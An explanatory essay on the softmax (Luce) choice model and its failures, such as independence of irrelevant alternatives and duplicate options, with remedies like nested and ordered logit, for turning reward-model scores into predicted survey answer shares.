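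The result fails if people only ever choose between two options. For pairs, the softmax requires only that the differences follow a logistic distribution, and the mathematician R. G. Laha showed in 1964 that other distributions can produce such differences. Yellott thinks Laha's example is too complicated to tempt anyone to base a theory of choice on it. Still, it means that even unlimited data on pairs, which reward models usually learn from, can't establish that the softmax is right for choices among four options.

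The random terms must also be independent for choices to identify their distribution. Suppose a chooser's mood adds the same random amount to every option's total. The same option still has the highest total, so the choices don't change, whatever distribution that amount has. A good fit for the softmax is therefore not evidence that anything in people's heads has a Gumbel distribution, and Luce's derivation doesn't use random terms.

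Three options are not enough to identify every other type of random term, though Yellott suspected they would be. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* reports that he found exceptions himself in 1978, and that for any number n there are two different types that give the same choice probabilities on all menus of up to n options but different ones with n + 1. The Gumbel result still holds because its proof relies on the Gumbel distribution's Fourier transform never being zero, a property the exceptions lack.

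He also offers a reason to expect Gumbel terms. Someone can choose between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Now put out ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk, and let the person take one. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among the models that meet his conditions, only the one with Gumbel terms guarantees this. The largest of k independent Gumbel terms is again a Gumbel term, shifted upwards by log k. Each drink gets the same shift, and it cancels. With normal terms, the largest of k varies less and less as k grows, so the share of the favourite drink creeps towards 1. (If only the coffee is duplicated, the softmax does change coffee's share, which is much harder to defend.)

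### What follows from the softmax

Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follows because the ratio p(i)/p(j) equals vᵢ/vⱼ, which doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. People can have good reasons to break this rule. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but will happily take one if there are two, because it is then no longer the last.

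The log-odds of pairs also add up. Write L(A, B) for the logarithm of the odds that A beats B, which under the softmax is simply the score of A minus the score of B. Then

L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C)

so two pair probabilities determine the third. A weaker consequence is strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. Every model that meets Yellott's conditions implies this, so a clear violation would count against the whole family.

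Finally, the softmax never makes a choice certain, however large the score gap. Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules* that real choice data almost always include options that nobody picked, and economists have extended Luce's rule to allow for them. One common approach removes some options from the menu, then applies the usual ratios to the rest. But an empty survey category doesn't by itself refute the softmax. If one person in a thousand holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss it 37 percent of the time.

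### A test with three options

Suppose people choose A over B 70 percent of the time, and B over C equally often. The odds are 7/3 in each pair, so for the softmax to hold, the odds of A over C must be 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.44, and people must choose A over C 84.5 percent of the time. If people choose from all three, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 5.44 to 2.33 to 1, so their shares must be about 62, 27 and 11 percent.

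If A actually beats C 75 percent of the time, the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not the softmax. At 65 percent they violate strong stochastic transitivity as well. At 45 percent they form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

To judge whether a departure is more than chance, compute

D = L(A, C) − L(A, B) − L(B, C)

and compare it with its standard error. If different people judge each pair, with n answers per pair, this is approximately

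√( Σ 1 / (n p (1 − p)) )

summed over the three pairs. With a result of 75 percent for A against C, D is −0.60. If 400 people judged each pair, the standard error is 0.19, so D is about three standard errors from zero and the softmax is in trouble. If only 100 people judged each pair, the standard error is 0.39 and the same result could easily be chance. Luce himself concluded in 1959 that a reliable test of his axiom would need very large samples.

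The test needs human choices, because a reward model that scores each response separately will always pass it. The model's pair probabilities come from score gaps that add up by construction. Most preference datasets don't contain the human choices the test needs, so an analyst will usually have to collect new ones. While doing so, it is worth also asking some people to choose from all three responses at once. Suppose A gets 50 percent of these three-way choices and B gets 35 percent, so that A gets 59 percent of the choices that went to either of them. If people choose A 70 percent of the time when offered only A and B, the ratio has changed with the menu, and IIA has failed.

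### Normal errors instead of Gumbel errors

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a random utility model with normally distributed terms. Economists call it the probit model, and they call the softmax the logit model. Suppose A is chosen over B 70 percent of the time, and B over C 70 percent of the time. In the probit model, each 70 percent corresponds to 0.524 standard deviations of the normal distribution. The two add up to 1.049, which gives A an 85.3 percent chance of being chosen over C, compared with 84.5 percent under the softmax.

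The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969. Each option has a threshold, and better options have lower ones. A random level of excitation arises, and the chooser picks at random among the options whose thresholds lie below it. If there are none, a new level arises. Setting all three models to give 70 percent for A against B and for B against C produces these predictions:

| Model | A beats C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
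|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (Gumbel terms) | 0.845 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Thurstone (independent normal terms) | 0.853 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Dawkins (thresholds) | 0.820 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Choices between pairs barely distinguish the softmax from Thurstone's model. Even if we knew both 70 percent figures exactly, we would need about 16,000 comparisons of A with C to have an 80 percent chance of telling the two models apart at the usual 5 percent significance level. With three-way choices, we would need about 1,400. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's own pair data very well. The models differ more in what they imply for larger menus. In Dawkins's model, for instance, C's share of the three-way choices doesn't depend on how good B is, as long as B lies between the other two. Yellott considers this much too strong to be generally true.

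The softmax and the normal model also give different predictions when preferences are lopsided. If A beats B 95 percent of the time and B beats C 95 percent of the time, the softmax predicts that C beats A in 0.28 percent of choices, while the normal model predicts 0.05 percent. The predicted share of a very unpopular answer can therefore depend heavily on which model an analyst uses.

Researchers rarely choose between the logit and the probit on evidence of this kind. Sun and colleagues write that the logistic form is preferred in game ratings because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* compares the softmax with a theory of noisy judgment from psychology, mainly for memory tasks, and finds that researchers seem to follow the tradition of their field. Zhang and Ying write that the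 logit and the probit are both often among the most accurate models when the options are close in utility, which is also when the two models are hardest to tell apart.

Unlike a normal distribution, the Gumbel distribution isn't symmetric, so choosing the worst option is not the mirror image of choosing the best. If people reject whichever of the three options above has the lowest total, they reject C, B and A with probabilities of 0.66, 0.27 and 0.08. A softmax with the signs of the scores reversed gives 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11. Luce proved in 1959 that no model with independent, identically distributed terms can make both kinds of choice follow matching softmaxes, unless people choose all the options equally often. Yellott avoids this problem by supposing that people reverse the scores but not the random terms when they look for the worst option. The problem affects data collection if annotators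 see four responses and mark the worst, but not if they compare pairs, because rejecting one response in a pair is the same as choosing the other.

### Two conditions with the same name

In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow applied to methods that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. It requires that the group's order of A and B depend only on how each individual orders A and B. Luce's condition compares choice probabilities on different menus, whereas Arrow's can fail on a single menu, if people change their opinion of C and the group's order of A and B changes as a result.

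A group of 100 people can satisfy Arrow's condition and violate Luce's. Suppose 40 people rank A first, 30 rank B first, and 30 rank C first with B second. With all three options available, 40 people choose A and 30 choose B. If C is removed, its supporters choose B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. The ratio of A choices to B choices falls from 1.33 to 0.67, which violates Luce's condition. A majority vote between A and B still meets Arrow's condition, because B wins by 60 to 40 regardless of what anyone thinks of C.

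A reward model that scores responses separately satisfies Luce's condition on every menu, but the scores it learned for A and B may depend on what people thought of C. Suppose 100 people compare all three pairs. From best to worst, 10 people rank the options C, B, A, 50 rank them B, A, C, and 40 rank them A, C, B. A wins 130 comparisons and B wins 110. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their number of wins, so A gets the higher score even though 60 people prefer B to A. If the group of 40 moves C to last place, B's wins rise to 150 and B overtakes A, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

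Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's score for a response summarises how that response did against others, so which responses score best depends on which ones the training data contain.

### Cyclic preferences

No set of preference scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. One person could have such preferences by judging different pairs on different grounds. For example, a buyer might choose the better of two phones when their prices are close and the cheaper one when their prices are far apart. If phone A is the best and most expensive of three, phone C is the worst and cheapest, and only A and C are far apart in price, this buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

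Researchers have long asked whether people really choose like this. Munos and colleagues trace the research back to a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky and don't treat the matter as settled. If someone judges each pair only once, a cycle may occur by chance. With pair probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845, the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155, or 7.6 percent. The chance of a cycle in the opposite direction is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.845, which is also 7.6 percent. About 15 percent of people would therefore produce a cycle even if the softmax described their choices perfectly. For any three options, the softmax requires cycles in the two directions to be equally common, so a clear surplus in one direction would be evidence against it. To show that an individual's preferences are cyclic, a researcher has to ask about the same pairs many times and find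 that the person's most frequent answers to each pair form a cycle.

Even then, the person might have had a consistent ranking at each moment but changed their mind between questions. A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose 25 percent of a population rank the options A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and 35 percent rank them C, A, B. Then 60 percent prefer A to B, 65 percent prefer B to C, and 75 percent prefer C to A.

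The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for this population are about −0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.13 for C. They imply that 43 percent prefer A to B, 48 percent prefer B to C and 58 percent prefer C to A, so each prediction is wrong by about 17 percentage points. The softmax over all three options gives 0.27, 0.35 and 0.38, while the true shares of first choices are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. These predictions happen to be much closer than the pairwise ones, although they make C the most popular option instead of B. In a perfectly balanced cycle, with a two-thirds majority in each pair, all the scores would be equal and the softmax would give each option one third. An analyst who saw only that distribution couldn't tell these strong preferences from indifference.

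Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise model, which can represent cycles. To get a distribution, they look for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. For the population above, this mixture is 0.30 of A, 0.50 of B and 0.20 of C. It picks the right favourite but gives C only 0.20, although 35 percent of people rank C first. The method is meant to choose what a language model should say, and its output, like that of the softmax, is not an estimate of poll shares.

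## Options that resemble each other

IIA fails most plainly when two options mean the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of guessing a person's favourite pet. Half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" have equal scores and the softmax gives each 50 percent. If "feline" is added as a third option, it gets the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing, and the softmax gives each option one third. The predicted share of dog lovers drops from 50 to 33 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If cat lovers pick one of the two words at random, the true shares are 50 percent for "dog" and 25 percent each for "cat" and "feline".

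In a random utility model, the problem comes from treating the random terms as independent. Someone who is unusually fond of cats is just as fond of felines, so the two words should share one random term. The softmax gives each word its own independent term, so cats get two chances at a high total. As with the cups of coffee in Yellott's example, listing an option under k wordings has the same effect as raising its score by log k (0.69 for two wordings and 1.10 for three).

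The same thing would happen to the worry question if it also offered "deeply worried" and a reward model scored that answer 2.0, the same as "very worried". The two answers would get 0.38 each, or 0.76 together, up from 0.61 for "very worried" alone. The other three shares would each shrink by 38 percent. Survey designers avoid such obvious repeats, but a list of reasons for not voting might well include both "I was too busy" and "I had no time". Neighbouring points on a rating scale also resemble each other, though less closely.

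*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) traces this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model that avoids the problem. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left or no aspect distinguishes the remaining ones. In the pet example, the chooser starts with "is a dog" or "is a cat", each with probability one half, so "dog" keeps a probability of one half however many words for cats are among the options.

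Economists usually illustrate this problem with buses, and *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) calls this example canonical. Commuters are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, the softmax predicts that only a third of commuters will drive.

### Duplicates in the training data

A duplicate option in the survey distorts the shares even if every score is right. Duplicates in the training data can also make the scores wrong, which is the main subject of Xu and colleagues' paper, first released in 2023. Suppose 60 percent of people like one idea, 40 percent like another, and nobody cares how an idea is worded. Annotators pick the best of three responses, two expressing the popular idea and one the other. Supporters of the popular idea split evenly between its two versions, so the responses get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices.

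A softmax can reproduce these shares exactly, but only by scoring the less popular idea higher by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If an analyst then offers one response of each kind, the softmax gives the less popular idea 57 percent, although its true share is 40 percent. If the annotators had seen only one response of each kind, they would have split 60 to 40 in favor of the popular idea, which would have scored higher by about 0.41.

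Xu and colleagues prove that this can ruin the chatbot as well as the scores. In their model, a language model writes every response on the menu independently. Let ζ be the fraction of its responses that express the popular idea, and m the number of responses on each menu. On menus that contain both ideas, the popular idea fills an average share of

F = (ζ − ζᵐ) / (1 − ζᵐ − (1 − ζ)ᵐ)

For menus of three or more responses, if the share of people who like the popular idea is below a threshold F, the chance that the trained model expresses that idea falls to zero as the data grow. This happens when the idea takes up more of the menu than its support would justify. With ζ = 0.8 and four responses per menu, F is 0.66, so an idea with 60 percent support disappears. The reversal is more likely the more often the original model already writes what most people want. With pairs, F is always one half,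 so an idea with majority support does not disappear. The same result has been proved for DPO.

Two other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model express each view as often as people hold it, and uses the logarithm of a text's probability as its score. In this example, the annotators' choices make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. If the popular idea has 10 wordings and the other has 100, the popular idea gets 15/(15 + 100), or 13 percent, of the output instead of 60 percent. Sequence likelihood calibration has the same flaw. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour ideas that take many words to express, because long texts have more paraphrases.

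When an analyst scores survey answers with an ordinary language model's log-probabilities, the bias is reversed, because the model spreads an answer's probability over all its wordings and the analyst reads the probability of only one.

Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote mostly short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, and told it to look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one 30 percent. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. In both sets, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time.

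The team fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each set and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response about 70 percent of the time. After training on menus of four, its accuracy was below 50 percent, worse than guessing. This is expected, because three GPT-4 responses that split 70 percent of the choices get about 23 percent each, while the GPT-3.5 response gets 30 percent. A reward model fitted with a softmax should therefore score the GPT-3.5 response 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 response.

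The experiment is narrow. It used no human choices, the three-to-one menus were designed to trigger the failure, and the paper reports results for one prompt, though the team says others gave similar results. The language models date from 2023, but the failure comes from how the scores are fitted, so a newer model trained on the same choices with the same formula should have it too.

One of the paper's illustrations contains a mistake. It describes an annotator who picks the concise response with probability 2/5, whether the menu has one informative response or three. Under IIA, this probability would fall to 2/11 when the menu grows from two responses to four, but the paper says it would rise to 2/3. A softmax fitted to the menus of four would predict 2/3 for the concise response in a menu of two.

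### Are pairs safe?

Xu and colleagues consider the flaw minor when developers train on pairs, which is the usual practice. For longer menus, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use this technique, called rank breaking, and rely on IIA to justify it. When IIA fails, the conversion can preserve the error. In the 30/30/40 example, each choice counts as a win over the two responses the annotator did not choose. The less popular idea then wins 40 comparisons for every 30 it loses against each wording of the popular one, so the fitted gap is again log(4/3).

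Full rankings would solve this problem. If annotators ranked all three responses, 60 percent would put both wordings of the popular idea above the other idea, so the pairs comparing the two ideas would split 60 to 40. A single choice from a long list is the format to avoid. Ziegler and colleagues used it when they had labellers pick the best of four texts.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, even with genuine pairs, adding a near-copy of an existing response to the data can noticeably change the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores. As before, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate, which the copy changes.

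Their example has three groups of simulated annotators, who compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food:

| Share of annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

If everyone follows these rankings, romance beats art 70 percent of the time and loses to food 60 percent of the time, while art beats food 70 percent of the time. The average win rates are 55 percent for romance, 50 for art and 45 for food. Adding descriptions that focus on restaurants, which the annotators treat like food, gives romance another opponent it usually loses to and art another it usually beats. Romance's average falls to 50 percent and art's rises to 57, so art takes the lead.

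The team found the same reversal in a simulation. When it trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons that included restaurants instead of 1,000 that didn't, the highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and acted as the annotators, so this demonstration again involved no human choices. The population also matters, because with only two camps, as in Xu and colleagues' model, adding copies can never reverse the order that pairwise comparisons produce.

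### What human choices show

Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented several ways a new option changes the odds between existing ones. In the similarity effect, the new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as "feline" does from "cat". In the decoy effect, also called asymmetric dominance, the new option raises the share of an existing option that is clearly better than it. Suppose a shop sells a cheap laptop and a powerful one, then adds a third that costs as much as the powerful one but is slower. Few people buy the third laptop, but more people choose the powerful one because it looks like a good deal in comparison.

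A new option can hurt or help the option it resembles. The decoy effect, where it helps, contradicts the softmax and every other random utility model whose utilities don't depend on the menu. In these models, adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one.

Most of these demonstrations involve three options and two menus. Testing IIA in general is much harder, because it can fail on any menu. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices needed to detect every possible failure grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the sum of the number of options on each menu tested. For all possible menus of n options, d is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is 28 for four options, 5,110 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty. If only pairs matter, d for twenty options is 380. The bound leaves out a constant, so these numbers show how quickly the difficulty grows and aren't sample sizes. Testing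 is more manageable for a question with only four or five answers.

The standard tests of IIA from economics are also unreliable. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which these tests often rejected IIA when it was true and failed to reject it when it was false, even with very large samples.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, built a more reliable test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Their model lets every option raise or lower the appeal of every other, which takes 11 free parameters for four options, compared with 3 for the softmax. The test checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. In simulated data that satisfied IIA, it wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as a test at the 5 percent level should. It strongly rejected IIA in two widely used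 datasets on how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to shops. Estimating the effects in this model requires choices from menus of more than one size, so pairwise choices alone aren't enough.

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) reanalysed the travel data and found that the effects were no longer significant after controlling for differences between the travellers. People with different menus may also have different tastes. Someone without a car can't choose to drive, and may have settled near a train line because they like trains. If we compare such people with car owners, removing the car from the menu seems to change the odds between train and bus. In hotel bookings from Expedia, however, the effects remained significant after a similar adjustment. Analysts can avoid this problem by assigning menus to people at random.

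Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) ran two online surveys about 100 foods for *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*. Participants saw a target food and picked the most similar item from a menu. The team designed the menus in one survey to provoke violations of IIA and drew them at random in the other. They found significant violations in both surveys, nearly as strong with the random menus as with the designed ones. A population can violate IIA as a whole even if it consists of groups that each satisfy it, but a separate test found no sign of such groups among the participants. This is good evidence that IIA can fail on ordinary menus, although judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference.

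*Rational Choice and the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Seidl and Traub, 1996), an older experiment on people's own decisions, found that only 38 percent of its 45 subjects made the same choice after two irrelevant options as they did when facing the problem afresh. The figure is imprecise because the sample was small, and some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

None of these studies used opinion surveys. They give us enough reason to doubt that IIA holds for the options in a survey question, but we can't use them to predict how large the error will be on a given question.

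### Merging duplicates

The simplest remedy is to merge duplicates before applying the softmax. The analyst groups options with the same meaning, gives each group a single score, and runs the softmax over the groups. "Cat" and "feline" become one option, and the probability of "dog" returns to one half. The analyst must also merge the survey's shares by adding up the respondents who chose either wording. Adding the probabilities after the softmax doesn't help, because "cat" and "feline" would still total two thirds.

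If the wordings have different scores, their average is a reasonable score for the group, since the difference is probably a reaction to the words. Summing their exponentials would bring back the double counting.

Merging requires deciding whether each pair of options belongs together, which isn't always clear. "I was too busy" and "I had no time" can probably be merged. "I was too busy" and "the queue was too long" are both about time, but they give different causes, and a researcher might care about the difference. Merging also discards information about how people divide between the merged answers. The analyst should choose which options to merge before seeing how merging affects the results.

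### Nested logit

Nested logit handles partial resemblance. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests, and every nest gets a parameter μ between 0 and 1 that describes how distinct its members are. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes the result as a choice in two stages, first of a nest and then of an option within it. Each nest has a weight

V = (Σ exp(sⱼ / μ))^μ

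where the sum covers the options in the nest. The probability of an option is then

p(i) = (V of its nest / sum of V over all nests) × (exp(sᵢ / μ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / μ))

At μ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. As μ approaches 0, the weight of a nest approaches the exponential of its highest score, so extra wordings add no weight.

Suppose "cat", "feline" and "dog" each have a score of 0, and "cat" and "feline" share a nest while "dog" has its own. At μ = 0.5, the cat nest has a weight of 2^0.5, or 1.41, and the dog nest has a weight of 1. "Dog" gets a probability of 1/2.41, or 0.41.

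| μ | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing an option now benefits its closest substitute most. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) identifies this property as the difference from the plain softmax. If "feline" is removed at μ = 0.5, "cat" and "dog" each end up with half the probability. "Cat" gains 71 percent of the lost share and "dog" gains 29 percent, whereas the softmax would have divided it equally.

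The analyst has to choose the nests by judgment or learn them from people's choices. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, present what they call the first algorithm for learning nests. The analyst also has to estimate the parameter μ from people's choices. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) warns that fitting μ and the scores together can leave the software stuck on a solution that isn't the best. This matters less for a reward model because its scores are already fixed, so the analyst can try a range of values for μ and keep the one that makes people's choices most likely. As with the temperature, those choices should come from questions that the comparison doesn't use.

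A low μ also magnifies small score differences inside a nest, because the formula divides the scores by μ. Suppose a reward model scores "feline" 0.3 below "cat" because the word is less common. In a plain softmax, "cat" is 1.35 times as probable as "feline", but at μ = 0.1 it is 20 times as probable. This hardly affects the share of "dog", but the split between "cat" and "feline" then mostly reflects how the reward model scores word choice. If two options are exact duplicates, merging them is safer.

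Nested logit also keeps part of IIA. According to *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the odds between options in different nests depend on all the options in those two nests and on no others. The odds between two options in the same nest stay the same whatever other options are available. Because nested logit with these values of μ is still a random utility model, it can't reproduce a decoy effect.

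### Training that resists duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues change the training instead. Their method gives every response a weight equal to the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies split the possible responses near them, so each gets a small weight. The method then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. In the Paris example, if food and restaurants each had half the weight of romance or art, the weighted win rates would be the same as before restaurants were added.

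This fit is provably robust, meaning that adding a copy of an option changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. In the simulation, adding restaurants to the data left the average scores for romance, art and food roughly the same.

The method needs a definition of "all possible responses" and a measure of distance between texts. The team used embeddings (numerical representations of text) and tried two definitions, and the method resisted the copies under both. The proof assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but each response often appears only once in a reward model's training data. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, but do not establish how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

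Someone who audits another developer's reward model can't retrain it, and retraining would solve only part of the problem. The robustness condition requires near-copies to get nearly equal scores, so "cat" and "feline" would still tie, and a softmax over the menu would still give "dog" one third. Even a reward model trained to meet this condition needs merging or nested logit when its scores are converted to probabilities.

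### Adding a paraphrase

An analyst can measure the problem on any question by adding a paraphrase of one option, scoring the longer list, and seeing how much the other options' shares change. Ideally they wouldn't change, and the original option and its paraphrase would split the original option's share.

If the prompts don't list the options, adding a paraphrase leaves the existing scores unchanged, so only the paraphrase needs scoring. If it gets the same score as the original, the new shares can be calculated from the original's share p. Every other option's share is multiplied by 1/(1 + p), and the combined share of the two wordings rises from p to 2p/(1 + p). The increase is largest, at about 17 percentage points, when p is about 0.41. Scoring the paraphrase is useful because it measures the gap between the two scores. If the paraphrase scores 0.5 lower than the original, wording affects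 the reward model's scores, and it may also contribute to the gaps between options that differ in meaning.

When the prompts list all the options, adding a second wording of one option means the analyst has to score every option again, and the outcome is harder to predict. For the other options' shares to stay the same, the scores of both wordings would have to fall by log 2, or 0.69, relative to the rest. Standard training on pairs does not teach a reward model to make this adjustment, so a full correction would be surprising.

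Comparing only the odds can miss changes in the shares. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines an index of how much a language model's odds between two options change when an irrelevant option is added. A softmax with fixed scores passes such a test perfectly. In the worry example, adding "deeply worried" leaves the odds between "somewhat worried" and "not very worried" unchanged, but each answer loses 38 percent of its share.

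The analyst should repeat the check for each option, using two or three paraphrases, and do so again after merging or nesting similar options. If a paraphrase changes the shares by more than the difference between two groups of respondents, a claim that the reward model is closer to one group may depend on how the survey worded its answers.

The same check works on people. A survey can show the original menu to a random half of its respondents and the longer menu to the other half. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference in a share near 0.61 is about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 0.76 would be easy to detect.

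## Ordered answers, neutral answers and refusals

The softmax ignores the order of answers such as "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Suppose a reward model scores these four 1.5, −0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.05, as it would for any four answers with those scores. A group of people could split this way, but it would be odd for "agree" to be so much less popular than the answers on both sides of it. The reward model may have given "agree" a low score because of its wording. The Wasserstein distance uses the order when comparing two distributions, but it can't correct a distribution that the softmax got wrong.

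### One position and several thresholds

The ordered logit model builds the order in. Each person has a position on a line, which is the group's typical position m plus a random term from the logistic distribution. Thresholds cut the line into intervals, one for each answer, and people give the answer whose interval they fall in. If the answers run from lowest to highest and cₖ is the threshold above answer k, then

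P(answer k or a lower one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cₖ − m)))

Each answer's share is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. With thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5 and a position of 1, the formula gives 0.08, 0.27 and 0.62, so "disagree" gets 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19.

| Position m | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
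| 1 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The softmax has a separate random term for each option, while the ordered logit has only one per person, so the two models give different predictions when an option is removed. Suppose a survey drops "strongly agree" and the group's position is 1. In the ordered logit, if the other thresholds stay the same, everyone who would have said "strongly agree" now says "agree", and the share for "agree" rises from 0.35 to 0.73. The softmax instead rescales the remaining shares, which would raise "agree" to only 0.57 and "strongly disagree" from 0.08 to 0.12. The ordered logit's prediction is more believable, although some people might interpret "agree" differently once it is the strongest answer available.

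With a single threshold at zero, the ordered logit is the Bradley-Terry model and m is the score gap between "agree" and "disagree", so an analyst could compute m by scoring those two replies with a reward model. The thresholds have to come from people's answers, because training on pairs doesn't determine where "agree" ends and "strongly agree" begins. As with the temperature, the analyst should fit them on questions outside the comparison, but these questions need to have the same answer scale.

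With one group and one question, an ordered logit can fit any set of shares above zero by adjusting its thresholds, just as a softmax can. It limits which shares are possible only when several groups or questions use the same thresholds. Each group then needs one number instead of three, which helps when groups are small, and an odd score for one answer distorts the result less.

Sharing thresholds also makes the model rigid. Suppose a group's answers split 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent. With the thresholds above, the group's best-fitting position is 0, and the model predicts 18, 32, 32 and 18 percent. Adding a second number for the group's spread fixes this case, since dividing every cₖ − m by 3.7 gives the right shares. But no position and spread can produce shares of 35, 15, 35 and 15 percent with these thresholds. The plain softmax is safer when a group has several camps, provided the scores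 are good.

The model also requires answers that lie on a line, and many don't. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, examined OpinionQA, a dataset of US survey questions from the Pew Research Center, and report that roughly 40 percent of its answer sets have a clear order. Others are only loosely ordered, such as one that runs from more women than now but still fewer than men, through about equal numbers, to more women than men. Some are plain categories, for which an ordered logit makes no sense.

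### What "neither" means

A neutral answer listed last can be mistaken for one more point on the scale. One question in Elle's audit asks about the effect on the country of a future in which racial minorities make up most of the US population. The answers run from "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", followed by "neither a good nor bad thing" in fifth place. Numbering them in the order listed would put the neutral answer beyond "very bad". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who introduced OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoid this by giving a final "neither" or "about the same" the average of the other answers' numbers. Here that is 2.5, halfway between "somewhat good" and "somewhat bad".

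The neutral midpoint suits people who think the change will make little difference. It also suits people who think the good and bad effects balance out, though they may hold that view firmly. It doesn't suit people who chose "neither" because they know nothing about the subject, since they have no position on the scale. If 30 people in 100 choose "neither" and 10 of those 30 have no opinion, the neutral share among people with an opinion is 20 out of 90, or 22 percent.

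Researchers interpret the middle of a scale in different ways. Merzlyakova and colleagues also used a test of gender stereotypes in which "unknown" is the correct answer whenever the text doesn't settle the question. When they turned the test into agreement scales, they had no equivalent of "unknown", so they used the middle instead. A middle answer in their test therefore means a lack of information, whereas Santurkar and colleagues treat it as a halfway opinion.

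A language model's neutral answer can be just as hard to interpret. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model chose "undetermined" from a menu when asked who is bad at maths, strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, and named the boy when it had to answer in its own words.

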